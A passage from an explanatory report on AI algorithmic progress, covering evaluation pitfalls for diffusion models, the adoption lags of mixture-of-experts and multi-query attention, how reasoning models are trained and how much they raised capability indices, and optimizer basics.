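Small differences in FID can depend on how researchers calculate it. DDPM scored 3.17 when its images were compared with the training set, as was standard practice, but 5.24 when they were compared with the test set. That gap is far larger than the 0.09 by which it beat StyleGAN2-ADA. A model could also get an excellent score against the training set by copying its images.

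Dhariwal and Nichol recalculated most scores with the same code, because small implementation differences can change the result. They couldn't do this for LOGAN, the GAN with an FID of 3.36 at 128 pixels, so the 12% improvement over LOGAN is less certain.

FID also combines realism and diversity in one number. Stronger guidance makes individual images more convincing but less varied. At 256 pixels, raising the guidance strength from 1 to 10 worsened FID from 4.59 to 9.11, although the images were more realistic by a separate measure. The date when diffusion models overtook GANs can also depend on the score used. The older Inception score is higher when images show recognisable objects from a variety of classes, and it involves no comparison with real images. By that score, Song and Ermon's model already beat the GANs in their unconditional comparison in July 2019, by 8.87 to 8.80.

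The main problem with using FID to study efficiency is that it does not measure model size or computation. LSGM set its record of 2.10 with about 475 million parameters, while CLD-SGM reached 2.23 with about 100 million. NCSN++ needed 2,000 steps to reach 2.20. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that DiT, a diffusion model, and StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, produced images of comparable quality, but DiT had four times as many parameters and diffusion models usually took longer to generate an image. It concluded that GANs offered the better balance of quality and efficiency.

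Better FIDs therefore can't fully explain why developers switched to diffusion. Diffusion models covered more of the variety in the training data, were easier to train and scale, and worked well with text prompts. FID on a fixed set of classes partly measures the first of these advantages and doesn't measure the others.

### A development lag instead of a scale-up lag

Diffusion's development lag, counted from the 2015 paper, was a little over four years by Inception score, five by FID on CIFAR-10 and six by FID on large ImageNet images, compared with about a year for the transformer.

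Diffusion spread quickly after DDPM. Eleven months later, OpenAI, which had not developed DDPM, set ImageNet records with diffusion models, and Stable Diffusion came out 26 months after DDPM. By comparison, the transformer took three years to get from its first success to GPT-3.

More compute would probably have shortened diffusion's early delay only slightly. The change in loss that cut the FID from 13.51 to 3.17 didn't require more training compute, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, though faster hardware would have made it easier to generate test images. Some of DDPM's parts didn't exist in 2015, such as the transformer's position signal, which DDPM used to give the network the noise level. It's unclear how much DDPM depended on them. The long gap before 2019 seems to have come mostly from a shortage of the right ideas and of people working on a method that looked unpromising.

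The two delays would affect an efficiency trend differently. The transformer's gain kept growing as training runs grew. Diffusion did not raise the record for image quality while it trailed other methods, and then most of its improvement came within about two years.

By 2025, diffusion was well established in video, where Google used latent diffusion in its Veo 3 generator. In images, it had a serious rival in the generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. That generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Diffusion had made the least progress in text, where Google presented its Gemini Diffusion model as an experiment in May 2025.

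## Mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention: methods that waited for scale and software

Mixture-of-experts models worked well by 2017 but became common among leading language models only in 2023 and 2024. They mostly needed software to spread a model across many chips, training recipes that kept it stable, and evidence that their advantage would last as models grew, whereas diffusion models had needed better ideas before they could compete.

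### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of an ordinary transformer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small gating network, or router, that picks a few experts for each token.

The router scores every expert, keeps the highest scores and sets the others to zero. If *x* is the vector for a token, *E*ᵢ(*x*) the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) its weight, the layer's output is

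*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

With 64 experts, the router might give expert 5 a weight of 0.7, expert 41 a weight of 0.3 and the rest zero. The program runs only those two experts and adds up their weighted outputs. The next token may go to a different pair.

This lets the number of parameters grow much faster than the amount of computation. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, count 4*d*² parameters for attention and 8*d*² for a feed-forward network in a layer of width *d*. If each token uses one expert of that size, the totals are:

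| Experts per layer | Parameters per layer | Parameters used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary transformer) | 12*d*² | 12*d*² |
| 8 | 68*d*² | 12*d*² |
| 64 | 516*d*² | 12*d*² |

A layer with 64 experts has 43 times as many parameters as an ordinary one but needs hardly any more arithmetic, because the router is small.

### From 1991 to DeepSeek-V3

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* traces mixture-of-experts to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. The sparse version for language came in January 2017 with *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, which describes layers with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which process each example. The transformer did not exist yet, so the experts sat between LSTM layers. These models already beat leading language and translation models with less computation, so the development lag was 26 years from the first idea.

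Researchers then moved the method into transformers, where they faced four problems. One was uneven load. If a router favours one expert early, that expert gets more training and improves, so the router sends it even more tokens. The other experts learn little, and the chip that holds the overused expert slows down all the other chips. The usual remedy was an extra term in the loss that penalises uneven use. Later methods guaranteed an even split by assigning tokens with a separate algorithm, or let each expert take the tokens that scored highest for it. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 pioneered a way to balance the load without the extra term.

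Training could also become unstable, partly because a tiny change in the scores can send a token to a different expert. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and Zoph (2021) simplified the routing by sending each token to a single expert, and changed the network's initial weights. They report the first large sparse models trained with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of the usual 32-bit format.

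Communication between chips was harder to solve in theory alone. Different chips hold different experts, so in every mixture-of-experts layer the program has to send each token's vector to the right chip and collect the result. *GShard* (2020) provided software that automatically divides a very large model among chips. Fedus and Zoph's simpler routing then reduced the traffic.

Memory is still a problem for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, but the chips must hold all 671 billion, which take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. Spreading the experts over many chips makes this practical for a company that serves many users at once, but doesn't help someone with a single graphics card.

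Mistral AI released Mixtral, which sends each token to two of eight experts, in December 2023. DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3's, estimated as 6 × active parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens. By July 2025, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) called mixture-of-experts a dominant architecture for efficient scaling in *Towards Greater Leverage*, citing the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI for the leading designs. Gundlach and colleagues report that methods for increasing the number of experts were still improving in 2026.

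### How much of the delay was tooling?

The adoption lag, counted from January 2017, was almost seven years if it ended with Mixtral and almost eight if it ended with DeepSeek-V3. It may have been shorter at companies that keep their designs secret, such as OpenAI, which did not disclose GPT-4's architecture in 2023.

Missing tools can account for roughly the first four years. By January 2021, Google researchers had software for splitting up the experts, a recipe for stable training, and models with up to a trillion parameters, and Fedus and Zoph published their code. But other developers still had to adapt these methods to their own chips and software, so their tooling lag continued after publication.

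Expectations may explain some of the remaining three years, because a lab planning a very large model in 2022 had a published reason to keep it dense. That year, Clark and colleagues concluded from their scaling experiments that dense transformers would overtake mixture-of-experts models at large sizes, and Artetxe and colleagues found that the efficiency gap between the two narrowed with scale. Krajewski and colleagues put the crossover in Clark's study at about a trillion parameters.

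That prediction depended on training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. As models get bigger, a fixed amount of text leaves them all undertrained, and the effect is worse for mixture-of-experts models because they need more text. The formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted give an optimum at 10²² FLOP of about 320 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model and 180 billion for a dense one. When researchers let the amount of text grow with compute, the crossover disappeared. Nobody has shown that the mistaken forecast changed a developer's plans, but better software couldn't have shortened this kind of delay.

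### Why estimates range from 2-fold to 20-fold

Published estimates of the training compute that mixture-of-experts saves differ by a factor of ten:

| Source | Gain over a dense model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Up to 2 | Earlier published comparisons |
| Fedus and Zoph | 4 | Training speed compared with T5-XXL |
| Fedus and Zoph | Up to 7 | Training speed compared with smaller T5 models |
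| Tian and colleagues | Over 7 at 10²² FLOP | Formula fitted to over 300 models, then one test |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, over 40 above 10²⁵ | Formula fitted to over 100 runs |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives a range of 7 to 11. The upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's dense Llama 3.1-405B. The two models differ in many other ways and were trained on different chips, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the experts themselves contributed.

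Gundlach and colleagues took the 2-fold figure, a cautious upper limit, from five earlier studies because routing and load balancing are hard to get right in tiny models. They applied it at every scale, so it is not evidence that the gain stays constant.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group trained models with up to 28 billion parameters, using at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each experiment behind their formula. They varied the experts' size and the share of experts that each token uses. Smaller experts allow more combinations. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of text on three topics in three languages. A model that uses one expert at a time needs nine experts to cover every pairing, while one that uses two smaller experts at a time needs only six, three for topics and three for languages.

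The next table applies their formula to four designs to show how much the design matters. It takes the logarithm of compute to base 10 and that of expert granularity to base 2, which reproduces the researchers' main results. Granularity here is twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, so a higher number means smaller experts.

| Share of experts used | Granularity | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
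|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 12.5% | 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 3.1% | 2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 3.1% | 12 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and at that ratio the formula gives a gain of about 2. The 7-fold gain needs a much sparser model with small experts, a design that researchers developed mainly from 2024 onwards. So both estimates can be about right for different generations of the method, and 2 is reasonable for the period up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues study.

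To test the prediction of 7, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The sparse model averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, although the dense model scored much higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (48.0 versus 35.7). These results support the estimate well, but they come from a single pair of models.

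The 20-fold estimate is harder to reconcile. Krajewski and colleagues' models had small experts and used one sixty-fourth of their expert parameters for each token. For a design like that, the formula of Tian and colleagues gives only about a 5.5-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so sparsity and expert size explain little of the difference. Training settings may explain some of it, since Tian and colleagues note that they adjusted the learning rate and batch size to each compute budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues kept their settings uniform. Another possible reason is that the two groups fitted different formulas. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws for these models, including the one by Krajewski and colleagues, and none of them covers all five variables in its own law.

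### Does the gain grow with scale?

Both groups that trained models on suitable amounts of text found that the gain grows with compute, though slowly. A rise from 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to 40-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP is about 15% per tenfold increase in compute. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain rises by 26% per tenfold increase for the sparsest design in the table and by 11% for the least sparse. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a sparse model's gain would rise by 9% to 15% a year. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, by comparison, rises by an estimated 63%.

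Even this slow growth is uncertain at the largest scales. Krajewski and colleagues' biggest mixture-of-experts model had 3.7 billion parameters, about 86 million of them active, so their runs used at most around 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 40-fold figure is for more than 100,000 times as much compute. Their fit also puts the lowest achievable loss at 0.47, while the studies of other web text that Gundlach and colleagues cite put it between 1.68 and 2.01. Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on a long extrapolation. The comparisons by Fedus and Zoph suggest the opposite trend, with a smaller speed-up over the larger T5 model, though the two tests used different sparse designs.

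If the benefit of mixture-of-experts does grow only slowly with scale, a developer gets most of it immediately on switching, and bigger training runs add only a little. The field's average efficiency would then rise gradually mainly because developers switch at different times and designs improve, for example through smaller experts.

### Multi-query attention and the memory problem

Multi-query attention makes a trained model produce text faster but saves almost no training compute, so it hardly shows up in the efficiency trends.

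For every token, each attention head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each value to use. When a model writes text one token at a time, the program stores all the earlier keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache can become very large, and the chip has to read it for every new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

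*Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) proposed that all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values while keeping separate queries. This shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads whose keys and values are 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, its cache for a text of 2,048 tokens would take

2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 × 2,048 ≈ 9.7 billion bytes

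or 9.7 gigabytes, where the first 2 counts keys and values. Sharing would cut that to 0.1 gigabytes. For a small model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 numbers, and a text of 1,024 tokens, the cache takes only 38 megabytes to begin with, so there is much less to save.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) treats multi-query attention as a method whose value appeared only with scale. He writes that researchers in 2019 tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a paper he worked on, gives figures showing that the 2019 tests already found a large benefit. The time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a 12-fold speed-up. Training time barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, and translation quality was about the same, with a BLEU score of 28.5 compared with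 28.4.

The speed-up from multi-query attention was already visible in small models. But in 2019, few developers were running large text generators for many users, so most had little use for faster generation, and a slight loss of quality was enough reason to keep the usual design. Google used multi-query attention in PaLM in 2022. Other developers used it in Falcon and StarCoder in 2023, about three and a half years after it was introduced.

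Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) addressed the loss of quality in *GQA* by dividing the heads into groups, with the heads in each group sharing one set of keys and values. Eight groups would reduce GPT-3's cache to 0.8 gigabytes. Grouped-query attention came close to ordinary attention in quality and was almost as fast as multi-query attention. The paper also showed how to convert an existing model with 5% of its original training compute, so developers could try the change without training a new model from scratch. Meta used grouped queries in the larger Llama 2 models two months after the paper appeared, when the problem it solved was already expensive and familiar.

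### Testing which methods need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also reports an experiment testing which methods help more as compute increases. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. They measured a method's gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps it needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If a method never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target.

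| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model | Final loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.542 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.418 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 | 3.532 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 | 3.498 |
| Rotary position signals | 1.87 | 1.35 | 3.398 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 | 3.287 |

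Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some earlier tokens. FlashAttention computes standard attention in blocks to reduce slow memory transfers.

The researchers conclude that multi-query and sparse attention depend on compute, because they hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. They classify the other three methods as independent of compute because those helped, or at least did no harm, at both sizes.

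But the results for the larger model contradict each other. Multi-query and sparse attention ended with lower losses than the unmodified model, so they must have matched its final loss within 50,000 steps, and by the researchers' definition their gains can't be below 1. Sparse attention's loss was much lower, which suggests a real benefit despite its reported gain of 0.96.

The methods classed as independent of compute don't fit their label well either, since their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. This may be because all the runs were short. The full-size version of this model needs about 600,000 steps to converge, so the two sizes may have been at different stages of learning. Two sizes are also too few to show whether the gain would keep falling.

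The clearest result is for FlashAttention, a tooling improvement. It barely changed the number of training steps but cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, so the speed-up grew with model size from 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold. A trend measured in FLOP doesn't include these time savings, although they can determine whether a lab considers a method practical.

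The experiment did not test the switch from older networks to the transformer, or mixture-of-experts, which the team considered too demanding to implement at this scale. Josephson's claim that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of past gains therefore rests on published results. Multiplying the team's own estimates together gives those methods 86% to 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This large majority depends heavily on estimates for the transformer and mixture-of-experts that come from comparisons between quite different models.

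Josephson infers that labs with a lot of compute have an advantage in finding the most valuable methods. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. The lab would still have to build the software.

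Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why so many successful methods favour large scale. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they may have looked for methods that would benefit from it. If so, with a fixed supply of compute they might have found more methods that help at every size.

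## Reasoning models: a method copied within months

Reasoning models became common among leading language models in about five months, while mixture-of-experts models took almost seven years. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering it. Their arrival is visible as a step in measured progress, unlike that of most inventions described so far.

### How the training works

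Reasoning training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Developers choose problems with answers that a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning.

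DeepSeek published one such method, GRPO, in early 2024. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Training makes the model more likely to produce text from attempts with positive scores and less likely to produce text from the others. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Over many rounds, the model more often does things that lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or starting again after a mistake. Its answers also tend to get longer.

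If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time will get at least one right answer in 90% of its groups of eight, but a model that solves it 1% of the time will do so in only 8%. This is one reason why Forethought suspects that the method works very badly below a certain scale. Small models also seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Researchers have measured how the gain from the transformer changes with compute, but nobody has done this for the reasoning method.

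### From prompting to training

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, January 2022) showed that a model solves more problems if its input includes a few examples with the reasoning written out. With such examples, Google's PaLM solved 57% of a set of school maths problems, up from 18%. Small models gained little or nothing. The technique changed only the prompt, so how well a model reasoned still depended on what it had learned in pretraining.

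Two months later, *STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) turned written reasoning into training data. A model wrote out its reasoning for many problems, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. The method already included the main idea of rewarding reasoning by its result, though the model had only 6 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) tried grading each step of a model's reasoning. People labelled about 800,000 steps in maths solutions as right or wrong, and the researchers used the labels to train a second model to pick the best of many solutions. It picked better than a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. DeepSeek later tried step-level rewards for its own reasoning model and gave them up, so they may not have been a necessary stage in developing reasoning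 models.

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, o1-preview ranked in the 62nd percentile of human competitors on programming contest problems, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published its own when it released R1 in January 2025. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, raised a model's score on a maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

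Epoch AI lists release dates along with scores on its Capabilities Index, on which a higher number means a more capable model. The next table compares early reasoning models with the ordinary models they most likely grew out of:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Release | Time after o1-preview | Rise in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – | 6.7 |
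| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 3 months | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4 months | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 4 months | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5 months | 7.5 |

The development lag was two and a half years if we count from STaR. Chain-of-thought prompting is a less suitable starting point because it was a finished technique that worked immediately. The adoption lag was four to five months, or six and a half for Google if we count from o1-preview to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first Google reasoning model to top the index. In August 2025, nearly a year after o1-preview, Epoch AI researchers still found no clear reasoning model in Meta's Llama family.

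These estimates of the adoption lags are probably a little too short, because OpenAI must have had a working version of the method before September 2024. "Copied" may also be too strong for what DeepSeek did, since it had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview. Still, the method had few of the obstacles that delayed mixture-of-experts. A developer could apply it to a model it had already pretrained, and the early reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

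### A step on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks.

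The best score rose by 3.8 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 (126.2) to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) in June 2024, then by 12.7 points in the next six months, to 142.7 for o1. Since the first reasoning models, the trend has been about 14 points a year, so those six months were unusually fast even by later standards. An older edition of the index gives rises of 4.2 and 12.3 points. Newer editions may differ again, because Epoch AI changed its fitting method in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, its list of publications.

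Reasoning accounts for only part of the 12.7 points. Six days before Epoch AI's date for o1, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary model that scores 135.2. Ordinary models had therefore gained 5.2 points since June, and o1 led them by the remaining 7.5.

Epoch AI also fits one straight line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting ordinary models. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the ordinary line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap is a reasonable estimate of the immediate jump, and equals about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. If ordinary models had continued at that rate, the gap would have grown to about 18 points by June 2026, with a quarter coming from the initial jump and the rest from faster progress afterwards. This can't be checked, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February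 2025 as a reasoning model.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Half a year of fast progress could be chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability: the Capabilities Index, an index of maths benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML, and the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

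The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models, and several curves that steepen over time. They fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

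Progress clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times faster afterwards. Some of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for a jump.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which developers have not trained their models much. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a change would be hard to detect.

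### Why the estimated break comes before o1

Other analyses that looked for a single date when progress sped up found one too early for o1 to have caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds a break in April, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below its threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Its procedure isn't very reliable, because on artificial data with no acceleration it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

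The early date may come from the shape of the fitted line. A standard fit with one break uses two straight lines that meet, so it can bend but can't jump. If the data jump upwards and then rise faster, the fitted line has to steepen before the jump to get near the later points. Epoch AI's separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A bent line fitted to both groups could therefore easily bend in spring 2024, even if nothing changed until September.

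Breaks are also hard to date. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online post, finds that METR's time horizons began to grow faster around February or March 2024, while Epoch AI puts the change in October 2024. In the post, repeatedly refitting the line without a random fifth of the models gave dates whose middle 90% ran from January 2023 to May 2024. This range does not include September 2024, but leaving out models can't correct an error that comes from the shape of the line.

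Progress may also really have sped up before o1. On the Capabilities Index, the best ordinary model improved by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and by 11.1 points in the year to February 2025. One commenter on the post suggests that developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without getting long reasoning from it, and points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unusual skill at programming. Another suggests that cleaner training data explains the speedup. Some of the later ordinary models also learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1.

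Another, simpler explanation for the flat year is that GPT-4 was far ahead of other models. It topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, and the later rise may partly be other developers catching up. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The April date is therefore weak evidence for an unknown earlier invention, although ordinary models improved too much during 2024 for reasoning to account for the whole rise.

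### How much pretraining compute reasoning is worth

The Capabilities Index does not correct for training compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg made that correction in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, which gave them o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o.

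On a set of difficult science questions, the estimated gain was about 9-fold. For Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. Ho and Berg conclude that early reasoning models improved roughly as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. That is close to the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but far below the transformer gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated at 2017 compute levels.

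The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough check. On its scale, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) raises capability by 0.168 points, on average across three generations of Meta's Llama models. The rise from GPT-4o (1.77) to o1 (2.28) is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21. The rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97) to 3.7 Sonnet (2.22) is equivalent to multiplying it by 4.4. These results lie on either side of 10. The check isn't independent, since Anson Ho worked on both studies. Using the slope for a single Llama generation instead of the average also changes the o1 result to between 13 and 70, depending on the generation.

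Ho and Berg acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimate. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. They ignore other improvements in pretraining, which may make the estimate too low. The gain also varies between tests. With its longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition maths as on the science questions.

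This saving also differs from those in earlier cases because the model needs more compute every time someone uses it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, the setting for long reasoning. Turning that on multiplies the number by another 10 to 20, so an answer can take 20 to 60 times as many tokens as one from its predecessor.

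### Why progress stayed fast after the step

The index has risen by about 14 points a year. If reasoning had been worth a single factor of 10, the index should have jumped once and then gone back to rising about 6 points a year. Developers may have kept increasing the compute they spend on reinforcement learning, built new environments for it, or let their models write longer answers. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to check the results, such as a software project that a model can edit and test.

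Longer answers are the easiest of these to study, because researchers can change the length without retraining the model. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. A tenfold gain would then be about 3.2-fold from each. This probably overstates training's share a little, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than its predecessor even without extended thinking.

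That comparison concerns the original step. For later progress, the cost of reaching a fixed score is a more useful measure. If newer models were better only because they wrote more, that cost should stay about the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain some of the fall. The paper also finds that much of the progress at the top required more expensive models, so longer answers probably still matter there.

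We can judge the role of environments by comparing tasks that developers train for with tasks they don't. Ho and Berg found a large gain in competition maths, where a program can check every answer, and little or no gain in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. WeirdML's steady trend fits this pattern. But reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, including one that tests open-ended creative answers. Either the skills carry over to other tasks, or developers have trained on a wider range of tasks than outsiders know.

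Evidence on the amount of reinforcement learning is weaker, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but GPT-5 scores 12.4 points higher on the index. A larger pretraining run can't explain that difference, but GPT-5 also had the initial benefit of reasoning, longer answers and probably better training tasks. Separating these causes would require training copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same tasks and comparing them at equal answer lengths.

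The pattern across tasks suggests that what developers train on matters a good deal. Longer answers are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because prices fell. It is still unknown how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning alone.

### Missing from the efficiency trends

The main estimates of training efficiency don't capture the benefit of reasoning training, because they measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, which this training doesn't aim to improve. Suppose reasoning training adds 20% to the training compute and leaves the loss on Wikipedia articles unchanged. The compute-equivalent gain measured by loss is then 1/1.2, or 0.83, so the method looks slightly harmful. The gain from the same training is about 10 when measured by scores on maths and science questions.

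Ho and colleagues couldn't have measured the effect of reasoning models anyway, because the 231 models they studied date from before o1. Adding newer models would help only if the performance measure changed too. Ablations that compare loss have the same limitation.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This is true of problems that no ordinary model could solve with a realistic amount of compute. Ho and Berg similarly note that there may not be enough text to train the hypothetical larger model in their comparison. But their method gives a usable number when reasoning models and ordinary models can both solve some of the problems.

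Including post-training in the trend would also require knowing how much compute post-training uses. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho writes that too little data is public to estimate how fast post-training compute grows. His best guess is that overall training efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

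## The Muon optimizer: from a public speed contest to very large models

Reasoning training spread quickly partly because developers could add it to models they had already pretrained. Muon changes pretraining itself, yet it also moved quickly to large models. It was used in a contest for small models in October 2024, and only nine months later, in July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with it. Muon's benefit may shrink as models grow, whereas the transformer's grew.

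### What an optimizer does

During training, backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each weight, which gives the gradient, and the optimizer decides how far to move the weights. Most large language models have used AdamW. For every weight *w* it keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, and of the squared gradient, *v*. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each step is

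*w* ← *w* − η(*m*/√*v* + λ*w*)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ sets the weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero. AdamW treats every weight separately, although most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices.

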